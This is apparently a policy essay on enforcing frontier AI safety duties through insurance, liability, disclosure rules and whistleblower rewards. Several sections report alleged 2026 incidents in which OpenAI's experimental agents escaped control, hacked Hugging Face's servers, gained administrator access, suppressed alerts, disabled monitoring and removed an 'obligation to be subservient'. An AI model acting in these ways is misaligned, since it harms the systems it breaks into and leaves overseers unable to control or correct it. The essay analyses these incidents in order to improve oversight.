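If every company had perfect information, behaved rationally and could pay for all the damage it did, liability alone would lead it to take the right amount of care, and insurers could not improve on that. How much insurers can help therefore depends on what distorts a company's decisions before it buys insurance. Trout finds several such distortions among frontier developers.

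The best-known argument for using insurers is that a developer may be judgment-proof, meaning that it couldn't pay for all the damage it caused. A premium makes the developer pay for that risk every year, at least up to the limit of the policy. Developers also underinvest in safety research because it is expensive and competitors can copy the results. An insurer that covered all of them would benefit wherever the research prevented a loss. A similar argument applies to the industry's reputation, which one company's disaster could ruin for everyone.

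Founders of technology companies also tend to be optimistic and tolerant of risk. Trout compares the race to build powerful agents to an auction in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. The company that moves fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger. Large insurers have more experience with rare disasters and tend to distrust risks they can't measure.

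Trout sees less room for insurance to reduce accidents that hurt customers, because buyers already put some pressure on companies to make safe products. Insurance has the most potential to reduce rare disasters that hurt outsiders, since customers have the least reason to prevent those.

Insurers don't always reduce the risks they cover. They put more effort into a few large policies than into many small ones, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to have made it worse, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm.

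Trout favours specialist insurers, especially mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders. A mutual's members keep any savings from preventing losses, and they have reason to watch one another. An ordinary insurer that pays to make a client safer may lose that client to a competitor, which can charge less because it did not pay for the improvement.

His argument about liability supports the case for clear rules. A liability insurer can save money by preventing harm or by helping its client avoid blame for it, for example by hiring lawyers to keep damaging evidence out of court. If the law is clear and makes the developer pay even when it was careful, there is less to argue about and prevention becomes the better investment. Under a negligence standard, courts often compare a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covered every developer might save money by keeping the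 whole industry's standards low.

Trout concludes that insurance could do a lot of good in frontier AI, but won't without government intervention. He recommends a "narrow" and "deep" requirement. Only the few leading developers would have to buy insurance, which would cover specified catastrophic risks up to a limit of about $2 billion or more. They couldn't use a captive, an insurance company owned by the developer, because moving money within the same business brings in no independent judgement.

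He expects insurers to stop offering such cover much beyond $500 million. He therefore thinks the government should encourage developers to set up a mutual, and threaten to make insurers form a joint pool if the developers don't. He thinks a broad requirement with limits of around $100 million and many exclusions would achieve very little.

Trout relies heavily on the example of nuclear power, where federal inspectors also visit the plants, so it's hard to know how much of the industry's safety is due to its insurers. In a mutual insurer with only a handful of members, the developers would also own the organisation that judged them, and they might all prefer a low standard and a low premium.

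### The record of cyber insurance

Insurers have covered hacking and data breaches since the late 1990s, and many people hoped they would make companies improve their security. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that insurers largely failed to do this and that AI would be even harder for them in several ways.

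The insurers lacked data. Companies had to report breaches of personal data, but they could usually keep other attacks secret and did so to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. Attackers also kept changing their methods. In 2019 and 2020, claims over ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, rose so unexpectedly that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Insurers also struggled to tell careful companies from careless ones. Most relied on long questionnaires, but a company can truthfully say it uses encryption even if it has set the encryption up badly. Insurers ended up basing most premiums on revenue or industry, so better security earned little or no discount. An insurer that demanded a proper inspection risked losing the customer to one that didn't.

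Even with access to a company's systems, insurers often didn't know which safeguards worked best, partly because of the lawyers they supplied to oversee investigations of attacks. These lawyers sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, because a plaintiff might use the record in court. Insurers therefore lost information that they could have used to prevent later attacks.

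If AI insurers behaved the same way, they would make it harder for everyone else to enforce the developer's duties. For example, a nonprofit suing over escaped agents would need the findings of an investigation that the insurer's lawyer would want to keep confidential.

Schwarcz and Wolff therefore prefer California's emphasis on reporting to a liability-based approach. CSIS accepts much of their criticism but thinks cyber insurers failed because nobody had built a way to verify their customers' security. It wants governments to license independent organisations to verify AI systems. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, sponsored the CSIS paper. Both agree that governments should collect data on AI incidents instead of waiting for insurers to do it.

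Lessons from cyber insurance apply only partly to frontier AI. A cyber insurer may have thousands of customers and can't afford to send engineers to each, but an insurer of frontier developers would have perhaps five and could inspect them all. However, five clients would generate very few claims to learn from. An insurer could write a sensible condition about isolating a computer from the internet, because engineers know a good deal about how to do that. It would find it much harder to specify how to prevent a model from deceiving the developer's staff.

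### Underwriters Laboratories

Fire insurers had more success with electricity when it was new and dangerous. In 1894 they backed the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, which tested electrical equipment so that they would know what was likely to cause a fire. It became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark now appears on billions of products. Weil (2026) writes in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that the laboratory earned its authority while it answered to insurers, who lost money when it was wrong.

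Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests themselves. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks this still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn. Frontier AI endangers many people who never chose to use it, so he doesn't expect customers to demand equally rigorous tests.

Fire insurers also founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. It writes model safety codes, which state and local governments turn into law, and insurers charge more in places that enforce those codes badly. In Kaplow's theory, clear rules are expensive to write. Here the insurance industry paid for much of the work because it expected to save money on fires.

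Fires were common enough for insurers to learn from, and a laboratory could overheat the same type of cable a hundred times. Nobody can study AI catastrophes this way. Everyday mistakes by AI products are more like fires in this respect, and a standard linked to insurance has begun to appear for them.

### The insurance market in late 2026

Most AI risk that insurers cover is "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes it. The broker Aon puts the share above 90%, according to Hindustan Times. Insurers can't reward anyone for reducing a risk they have never considered.

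Many insurers are now preparing to exclude the risk altogether. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions in January 2026. They apply to commercial general liability insurance, which businesses buy to cover ordinary claims by outsiders. The National Law Review describes what each one removes:

- **CG 40 47:** bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI.
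- **CG 40 48:** only the personal and advertising injury.
- **CG 35 08:** bodily injury and property damage from generative AI, under the part of the cover for products and completed work.

To deny a claim under an AI exclusion, an insurer may not need to show that AI was the only cause of the loss. The National Law Review warns that the phrase "arising out of" is often broader than business people expect. Wording from the insurer W.R. Berkley goes further and excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because the plaintiff's complaint mentioned AI.

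By the middle of 2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for these policies with regulators in 49 states (Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*). A filing gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion, but the number of policies that contain one is unknown. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. AIG, one of the large insurers with this option, says it adopts the standard forms automatically.

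An insurer that has excluded AI has no money at stake, so it has no reason to ask about safety. The exclusion could still put indirect pressure on developers, because a bank that learned its policy no longer covered an AI agent's mistakes would have a stronger reason to demand an indemnity or a test report from the developer. The bank could also change insurers. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has said it will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes AI exclusions.

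A few specialists do sell cover for AI, with conditions attached. The limits below come from Hindustan Times and CSIS.

| Insurer | What it covers | Highest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Errors by an AI model, such as accuracy below an agreed level | $50 million |
| AIUC | AI agents, if they are certified under its AIUC-1 standard | $50 million |
| Armilla AI | Underperformance, false output and regulatory violations | $25 million |

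AIUC-1 is the closest current equivalent to UL's early work. It sets safety and reliability requirements for AI agents, and outside evaluators check compliance every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026. The standard seems better suited to products that businesses sell than to a frontier developer's internal experiments.

Specialist policies can also have large gaps. Some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain. Anthropic admits that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior", so a black-box exclusion could remove most of the protection a frontier developer wanted.

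The largest developers also need far more cover than anyone offers. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount in a single copyright settlement. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover but that it doesn't exist.

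When Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026 (IT Masters Mag, *IPO de Anthropic*), it warned in its filing that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover (quoted in the National Law Review). It also said it may be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

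Companies list every plausible risk in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. Nearly a third of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing are about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Still, brokers and insurers describe the same shortage, so the warning is probably more than legal caution.

### Why one model can produce a thousand claims

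Insurers can usually predict their total payouts because their customers' accidents are mostly unrelated. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It should expect about ten claims, or $10 million, and will very rarely have more than 20 claims.

Now suppose all 1,000 businesses use the same AI model, and the only danger is a defect that would hit all of them at once. If the chance of this is also 1%, the average yearly payout is still $10 million, but the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. An insurer with $100 million in reserves could easily survive the earlier example, but the shared defect would bankrupt it. This is a correlated loss, and insuring more users of the same model makes it bigger.

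Thousands of unrelated companies now build on a few developers' models. CSIS considers this a main reason insurers offer developers so little cover. Schwarcz and Wolff describe a similar problem in cyber insurance, where an attack on Windows or Amazon's cloud could hit customers in every industry.

An insurer in this position has a much greater interest in the model's safety than any one of its customers does. It has no contract with the developer, but it could refuse to cover businesses that use a model without an independent test report. The developer would then risk losing many customers at once, which would give it a stronger reason to arrange the test than a request from one bank would.

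### How large does a policy have to be?

Suppose an insurer believes there is a 1% chance each year that a developer will cause a loss that exhausts its policy. A $2 million inspection would cut the chance to 0.5%. Whether the insurer should pay for the inspection depends on the size of the policy.

| Policy limit | Average yearly payout without inspection | With inspection | Saving | Worth $2 million? |
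|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.5 million | $0.25 million | $0.25 million | No |
| $300 million | $3 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | No |
| $400 million | $4 million | $2 million | $2 million | Breaks even |
| $5 billion | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million | Yes |

The specialists' $50 million limits are far too small to justify the inspection, and even the cover OpenAI reportedly had would be slightly too small. With a $5 billion limit, the insurer would save more than 12 times what it spent on the inspection.

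Insurers usually share very large policies, which weakens each insurer's incentive to inspect. If 20 insurers each took $250 million of the $5 billion, each would save only $1.25 million, so none would pay for the inspection alone. They would have to split the cost or let one of them act for the group.

The incentive also shrinks as disasters become less likely. If the chance were one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, halving it would save $250,000 a year on the $5 billion policy. Insurers also ignore damage above the policy limit. If a disaster would do $100 billion of harm, cutting its chance from 1% to 0.5% is worth $500 million a year to society but only $25 million to the insurer. The insurer therefore wouldn't pay for a $40 million safety programme that achieved this cut, even though it would be a bargain for the public.

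### Should developers have to buy insurance?

A developer has little reason to buy insurance for a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway. Weil therefore wants the law to require liability insurance, as nearly every American state does for car owners. He prefers this to auditors that developers choose and pay. The government would set minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay their claims, while the insurers would work out which practices were safe.

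Weil argues, against skeptics, that insurers can price a catastrophe that has never happened, since they covered satellite launches before they had data on losses, and nuclear reactors that had never melted down. Insurers can charge more when they are unsure of the risk, which rewards developers for making their systems easier to evaluate.

An insurer may not find out for a long time whether its price was too low. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one. During that decade a lenient insurer would look as competent as a strict one, and its lower prices would attract more developers. Weil's proposal would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones, which would help somewhat. Trout's solution is a single specialised insurer, so that developers could not switch to a more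 lenient one. But that insurer would have enormous power over which companies could operate, and a mistake in its standards would affect the whole industry.

AI also changes faster than most things insurers cover. Weil proposes one-year policies that each cover the whole developer, with a new assessment whenever the developer starts a frontier training run, releases a model's weights or finds capabilities beyond those the insurer evaluated. This seems workable, since businesses already renew most liability insurance annually.

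Cost is a smaller obstacle for the leading companies. Trout estimates yearly premiums of 6% to 10% of the coverage limit for policies of up to a few hundred million dollars. If insurers charged 10% for a $2 billion policy, it would cost $200 million a year, whereas Anthropic reported $16.3 billion of revenue for the first half of 2026. A new developer could find it much harder to pay. Weil argues that the system is working when a company can't afford to insure its practices. That's fair if the premium reflects real danger, but insurers might also charge a careful newcomer more simply because they have little experience with it.

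Weil concedes that insurers also couldn't pay the full damages from the worst disasters, so their premiums wouldn't reflect the full risk. He wants public oversight to continue for these cases. Courts could also award punitive damages after a near miss, based on the catastrophe that almost happened. He adds that precautions that prevent ordinary losses, such as better containment, mostly reduce extreme risks too.

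The Hugging Face incident illustrates this overlap, because a more dangerous model could escape in the same way. The argument is weaker for biological weapons. A model that could help someone make a deadly virus might not cause any smaller losses beforehand, so an insurer could collect premiums for years without looking into the danger.

### A government backstop

Some people in the industry want the government to pay for losses beyond what private insurers can cover. One precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made nuclear insurance possible. Congress did something similar for terrorism after the attacks of September 2001.

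CSIS prefers the nuclear model, in which the industry pays before taxpayers do. It cites a July 2026 report by 37 authors from AIUC and several other organisations, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The report suggested roughly $500 million of private insurance, followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions. If the fund held $20 billion and an AI disaster did $50 billion of damage, private insurance would pay the first $500 million, the fund the next $20 billion and the government the remaining $29.5 billion.

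Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated. Insurers already pay some AI claims under existing policies, and a separate market could develop, as one did for cyber risks. CSIS replies that if they are right, the government backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. This overlooks a form of moral hazard that Trout calls "charity hazard". A developer that expects taxpayers to cover its worst losses may take more risks long before anyone makes a claim.

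Deciding when an AI backstop should pay would also be harder than it is for nuclear power. The hundred or so American nuclear reactors are at known sites, and one federal agency monitors them. An AI failure could appear as thousands of separate losses in different industries, and insurers might argue for years about whether those losses had the same cause. After the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck fought over about $1.4 billion with its insurers, who said the attack was an act of war. They settled only in 2024. CSIS therefore wants the law to define in advance which failures qualify, how large the total loss must be and which official decides.

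Congress could offset some of the moral hazard by charging developers for the guarantee, but a flat fee wouldn't reward a developer for being careful. To set a fee that did, the government would have to estimate the same extreme risks that private insurers had found too uncertain to cover.

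## Which violations can an outsider see?

Insurers can ask to inspect a developer's test environments before they agree to cover it. Rivals, subscribers and nonprofits usually can't, so they can enforce a duty only if signs of a breach reach them another way. The table sorts four typical duties by how clear they are and how easily outsiders can see a breach.

| | Outsiders can see a breach | Only the developer can see a breach |
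|---|---|---|
| Clear rule | Publish a safety framework | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days |
| Open-ended standard | Make no misleading public claims about safety | Secure model weights adequately |

### Who could act on each duty

Anyone can check online whether a large developer has published its safety framework. A watchdog group that found nothing could tell the press and California's attorney general the same day. Suing would be harder, because a missing document rarely costs anyone money and false advertising law doesn't let a competitor sue a developer for failing to publish. A customer or insurer whose contract required the document could cancel or refuse to renew without proving a loss. But private enforcers add less here than for other violations, because the attorney general can also check the website.

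A published framework may also promise very little. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter federal rules, argues that California's SB 53 allows a company to write, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant.

The 15-day deadline for incident reports is just as clear, but outsiders don't know when the 15 days began. Suppose an engineer notices strange network traffic from an agent on 1 March. Her managers conclude on 20 March that the agent was deceiving them, and the company reports this to the state on 2 April. The company would say it reported within 13 days of discovery, but someone who dated the discovery from the engineer's first suspicion would count 32. The state office that receives the report knows when it arrived, but has to rely on the company for the date of discovery. If the company never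 sent a report, the office wouldn't know that one was due.

An insurer or large customer with a contractual right to a copy of every report would notice some late ones. To notice a missing one, it would also need the right to inspect the company's records. An engineer at the company would know when a report was late or missing, but SB 53 lets safety staff sue only over retaliation.

The deadline also applies only if the event counts as a critical safety incident. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the Act's reporting threshold. Even an outsider who knew every date in that case would therefore have found no missed deadline. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports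 that in August OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen the Act.

Misleading safety claims give rivals and customers their best chance in court, because a false statement can cost a rival sales and a customer the price of the product. Everyone can read the statement, but the evidence that it is false is usually inside the company. The attorney general can also sue, and California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. A competitor that read such assurances in June 2026 might have suspected they were false, but it would have had very little evidence until OpenAI's agents turned up on another company's servers.

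The duty to secure model weights is the hardest for an outsider to enforce. Security that is adequate against a teenage hacker may be useless against a foreign intelligence service, and a developer won't publish details that would help either of them. An insurer or a very large customer could act before a theft if its contract let it send in a security expert. A rival or a nonprofit would probably have to wait until someone stole the weights, and might not hear about the theft even then.

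A developer couldn't defend weak security just by showing that its competitors' security was equally weak. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. Many tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. The paper argues that American courts could also use voluntary standards, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, to judge what is reasonable. A detailed standard for securing model weights would therefore make the developer's duty clearer, but an outsider still couldn't see whether the developer had met it.

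### Why breaches stay inside the company

Many of the risks arise before a model has any outside users. A developer may use its most capable system internally for months to speed up its own research. Kierans and colleagues warn that such a system could have wider permissions than the public version while remaining invisible to regulators. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer releases a model, so a model used only internally doesn't trigger one. Large developers must send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state, but the public doesn't see them.

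When a violation harms only the developer, nobody outside has a reason to investigate. The California Attorney General alleges that swarms of OpenAI's experimental agents broke into the company's infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its servers because the servers were its own, but no customer or competitor was in a position to notice an attack on OpenAI's.

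Outsiders can't easily repeat a developer's safety tests. They can usually test only the public version of a model, while the developer may have run its own tests with the safeguards switched off. An outsider who tries for a week to get help with a cyberattack and fails may have been blocked by the safeguards, and so learns little about what the model can do without them. Even researchers with access to the same model might not have the same test questions, software tools or computing power. Developers have a good reason to keep some questions secret, since later models could otherwise learn the answers during training.

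Suppose a developer reports that a model completed 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and an independent group gets 40%. The developer may have made too little effort to bring out the model's abilities, or the independent group may have used easier tasks. Without the original test setup, a judge would have to decide which of two experts to believe.

California law makes violations even harder for outsiders to see, because it keeps incident reports confidential and SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify that companies comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions, and to reach only fairly egregious cases. The Hugging Face incident instead became public because the victim was able to detect the attack and willing to announce it.

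Sometimes even the developer doesn't know about a breach. OpenAI says it didn't know it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later, although some of the agents had allegedly found a way onto the internet by late May. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

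Better monitoring may not solve this completely. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that evaluation nonprofits such as METR have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

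Late discovery also delays the legal deadline. California's 15 days start at discovery, so a developer that monitors its agents badly has fewer deadlines to meet than one that monitors them well. New York's "reasonable belief" test helps if the developer's staff had the evidence, but not if nobody collected it.

A company that fears lawsuits could even choose not to look for safety problems. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Serious safety problems persisted there despite formal compliance procedures. AI developers have reasons to look for problems, since an escaped agent can damage their own systems too, but a penalty that depends on what the company knew weakens those reasons.

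Even when the harm is obvious, its cause may be unclear. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the intruder and traced its route back to an OpenAI test environment. They also found that one flaw in Hugging Face's own software had exposed passwords and other credentials, and another had let the agents run their own code on the company's machines. In a suit for damages, OpenAI could argue that these flaws partly caused the harm. A small company with poor logs might never find out whose agent had attacked it.

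The problem would be worse with a weapon, because the attacker might have used two chatbots, a textbook and advice from a friend. Kierans and colleagues point to nuclear law, under which a plant's operator remains liable for harm that others cause if the plant's security was inadequate. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer with inadequate safeguards from escaping liability by blaming the attacker, but the victims would still have to show which model had helped and what was wrong with its safeguards.

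### 27 public incidents, more than 80 in private

California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives a rough idea of how much outsiders miss. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that by the time it sued in November, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators of more than 80. If so, the public had heard about roughly a third of them at most. KPBS reports that the larger number also exceeds what outside researchers had discovered independently.

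No court has tested these figures, and they don't mean that OpenAI's agents carried out 80 successful attacks or that OpenAI broke the law 80 times. An incident might count as a loss of control even if the agent only opened a forbidden web page. Without a description of the other 53 or more incidents, an outsider can't tell which were trivial.

OpenAI began voluntarily publishing incident reports in September under a new disclosure framework. The first batch covered six incidents, including one in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). OpenAI therefore deserves some credit for the 27 incidents, since a company that published nothing would look better to anyone who only counted public incidents.

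Some incidents are also discovered late. OpenAI's models allegedly accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK. California's complaint lists foreign government databases holding sensitive health information among the targets that OpenAI and others identified only after the attack on Hugging Face in mid-July. If this refers to the Australian incident, as seems likely, the access went undiscovered for at least about two weeks. During that time, people whose records were in those databases could not have complained because they did not know about the access.

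OpenAI seems to have become faster at noticing such incidents. According to the complaint, on 20 September it detected within minutes that an agent had escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. A rule requiring developers to stop a run within ten minutes of such an alert would be clear, but only someone with access to the company's logs could have enforced it that day.

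### Checking a framework from public documents

Outsiders can at least compare a developer's promises with what it publishes later. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, did this for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53. In it, OpenAI promises to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also promises to place the model in one of three tiers for each risk, with different safeguards for each tier.

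Forlini reports that the safety documents for three releases (a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September) contained no tiers. A reader would have expected twelve, one for each kind of risk in each release. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project replied that the older framework doesn't assess loss of control.

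Anyone can easily repeat this check, but it shows only that OpenAI didn't publish the tiers. OpenAI may have assigned them privately and applied the right safeguards, or it may have done neither. It could also satisfy this critic by publishing four numbers in its next safety document, but outsiders would then have to decide whether to believe them.

Academic researchers have scored more companies, although on slightly different questions. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned eight promises that AI companies made in 2023 into a detailed scoring rubric. They gave credit only for behaviour the companies publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the 16 companies averaged 52%. For the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

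A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, so a company with excellent but secret security could score zero. The low scores for weight security are about what one would expect for a duty that outsiders can't observe.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores, which ranged from 8% to 35%, measure how good the promises are. A company could score well by promising a great deal and then ignore all its promises, and the researchers couldn't tell without seeing inside the company.

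### When does a breach still pay?

Economists have a simple condition for deterrence, which goes back to Gary Becker's work on crime in the 1960s. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the sanction it expects for breaking it is greater than the gain:

probability of detection × probability that the enforcer then wins × sanction > gain from the breach

Suppose a developer could gain $50 million by skipping a promised test and releasing its model early. If an enforcer discovered this and won in court, the developer would lose $500 million. These figures are invented to help compare the value of clearer rules with the value of better detection.

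| Probability of detection | Expected sanction if the enforcer wins half its cases | Expected sanction if it wins 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $12.5 million | $22.5 million |
| 30% | $75 million | $135 million |

If 5% of breaches are detected, a clearer rule that raises the enforcer's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only $10 million to the expected sanction, and the breach remains profitable. Even if the enforcer were certain to win, the expected sanction would be $25 million, half the developer's gain. If 30% are detected, the developer is better off complying even when the rule is so vague that the enforcer can prove a breach only half the time.

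Detection matters more in this example because it starts so low. The detection rate could rise twentyfold from 5%, whereas an enforcer that already wins half its cases can at most double its success rate. If outsiders already detected 90% of breaches but won only 5% of their cases, winning cases would matter more, and lawmakers should concentrate on writing clearer rules.

Clear rules still make a difference when detection is moderate. With a 0.5 chance of winning, the breach is no longer profitable once the chance of detection exceeds 20%. With a 0.9 chance of winning, that threshold falls to about 11%. Clear rules can also raise detection, because people look harder for breaches they expect to be able to prove. California's private enforcers test thousands of products for lead partly because a positive result is easy to turn into a case. But outsiders can't buy a developer's internal test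 logs the way these enforcers buy products in a shop.

California's figures don't measure a detection rate, because OpenAI chose to report the 27 incidents, out of about 80, that became public. It began its disclosure programme only after an attack that another company had already made public. A detection rate of 27 in 80, or around 34%, would be enough to deter the breach in the example, but a developer that expected each report to cost it $500 million would probably publish far fewer. Larger sanctions can therefore lower the probability of detection if the evidence comes from voluntary disclosure.

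SB 53's penalties are too small for the odds of detection or of winning in court to matter much. The maximum is $1 million per violation, so even if the state detected every breach and won every case, the developer in the example would keep $49 million of its $50 million gain. If the state detected 30% of breaches and won half its cases, the developer should expect to pay $150,000. Courts could impose more by counting one failure as several violations, but even if the state caught every breach, they would need to find more than 50 violations and impose the maximum for each to outweigh the gain. The $3 million maximum for repeat violations in New York and Illinois doesn't change the result.

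The EU's fines are large enough to deter such a breach if the chance of detection is reasonably high. A developer with $20 billion in worldwide turnover could be fined up to 3% of that, or $600 million. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected fine would be at most $27 million, even if the European Commission won 90% of its cases. With a 30% chance of detection and a 50% chance that the Commission wins, it would be up to $90 million.

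Losing business can also be a sanction. If 200 companies each paid a developer $2 million a year and could end their contracts over a broken safety promise, the developer would have $400 million of annual revenue at risk. With a 30% chance that the customers found out and all left, the expected loss would be $120 million in the first year alone, without any lawsuit. Some customers would stay because the broken promise protected only strangers, so the real figure would be lower. But even if only half left, the expected loss would be $60 million, more than the developer gained by skipping the test.

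## What could bring hidden violations to light?

A safety engineer who knows that her company skipped a promised test has better evidence than a watchdog group could gather from the company's website, but she may lose her job if she shares it. Auditors can see much of what she sees, and courts can order a company to hand over its records. The evidence often goes to officials, though, and customers, rivals and insurers may never see it.

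### Protecting insiders

In May 2024, OpenAI faced a backlash for pressing departing employees to sign agreements that would have stopped them from criticising the company, even over facts already public. According to *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025), the episode helped build support for legal protection, such as the right California's SB 53 gives safety staff to sue over retaliation.

Other employees have some protection too. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that an older labour law covers any employee who reports a violation of SB 53 to the government. Contractors and the outside firms that evaluate models have no such protection, although developers often hire contractors to look for dangerous behaviour in models.

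Clear rules make reporting safer for whistleblowers, who need "reasonable cause to believe" that they are reporting a violation or a catastrophic danger. It is easy to show that a company hasn't published a transparency report, but someone reporting a danger that breaks no rule has to judge whether it is serious enough to meet the Act's definition of a catastrophic risk. LawAI worries that this will discourage people from speaking up.

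Private enforcers gain very little from these reports. SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority and certain people inside the company. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* says it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, and whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. An engineer who sent test results to a customer, an insurer or a journalist couldn't rely on the Act for protection.

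The state also exempts whistleblowers' reports from public records requests, and from 2027 the attorney general will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them. A nonprofit would learn the details mainly if the attorney general sued and included them in the complaint. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets members of the public report critical safety incidents too. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

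California's labour commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, a trivial sum for a large developer. The employee's own lawsuit is a bigger threat. The EU's whistleblower directive also protects contractors, whistleblowers' relatives and, in some emergencies, people who go to the press.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would protect contractors as well as employees. A whistleblower who suffered retaliation could get her job back and twice her lost pay. But the bill offers no reward, so at best she would end up roughly where she started.

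### Paying insiders to sue

The federal False Claims Act lets someone who knows that a company has cheated the government sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Lawyers call this a qui tam suit. The whistleblower files the complaint in secret so that officials can investigate before deciding whether to take over the case. If the suit succeeds, she usually receives 15% to 25% of the money if the government took over, and 25% to 30% if it didn't.

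The Justice Department reported more than $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments under the False Claims Act for the year to September 2025, and 1,297 new qui tam suits. Both were records. More than $5.7 billion of that total came from health care cases, because the government pays for so much medical treatment.

An AI developer could already face a whistleblower suit under the False Claims Act if it lied to a federal agency to get paid. Suppose it falsely certified that an outside laboratory had tested a model, and the government lost $10 million as a result. The Act triples the damages to $30 million, so an engineer who exposed the lie by suing could receive $4.5 million to $7.5 million if the government took over her case. She would have to show that the lie mattered to the government's decision to pay, which would be much easier if the contract expressly required the test. The Act wouldn't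 help her if the company had broken a promise it made only to the public.

California could offer whistleblowers a share of SB 53's penalties. Its labour law already lets workers sue for certain penalties on the state's behalf and, since a 2024 reform, keep 35% of them for themselves and their colleagues. But a whistleblower who received a quarter of a $1 million penalty would get only $250,000, which is less than some researchers at leading laboratories earn in a year, and she might struggle to find another job in the industry. Very large rewards, on the other hand, could tempt someone to stay quiet while a small violation grew into a large one. If the EU paid an informant a quarter of a $600 million fine, for example, she would get $150 million.

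A federal reward of this kind would solve the standing problem that *TransUnion* created for uninjured plaintiffs. A qui tam plaintiff sues over the government's injury, and the Supreme Court held in 2000 that this is enough for standing.

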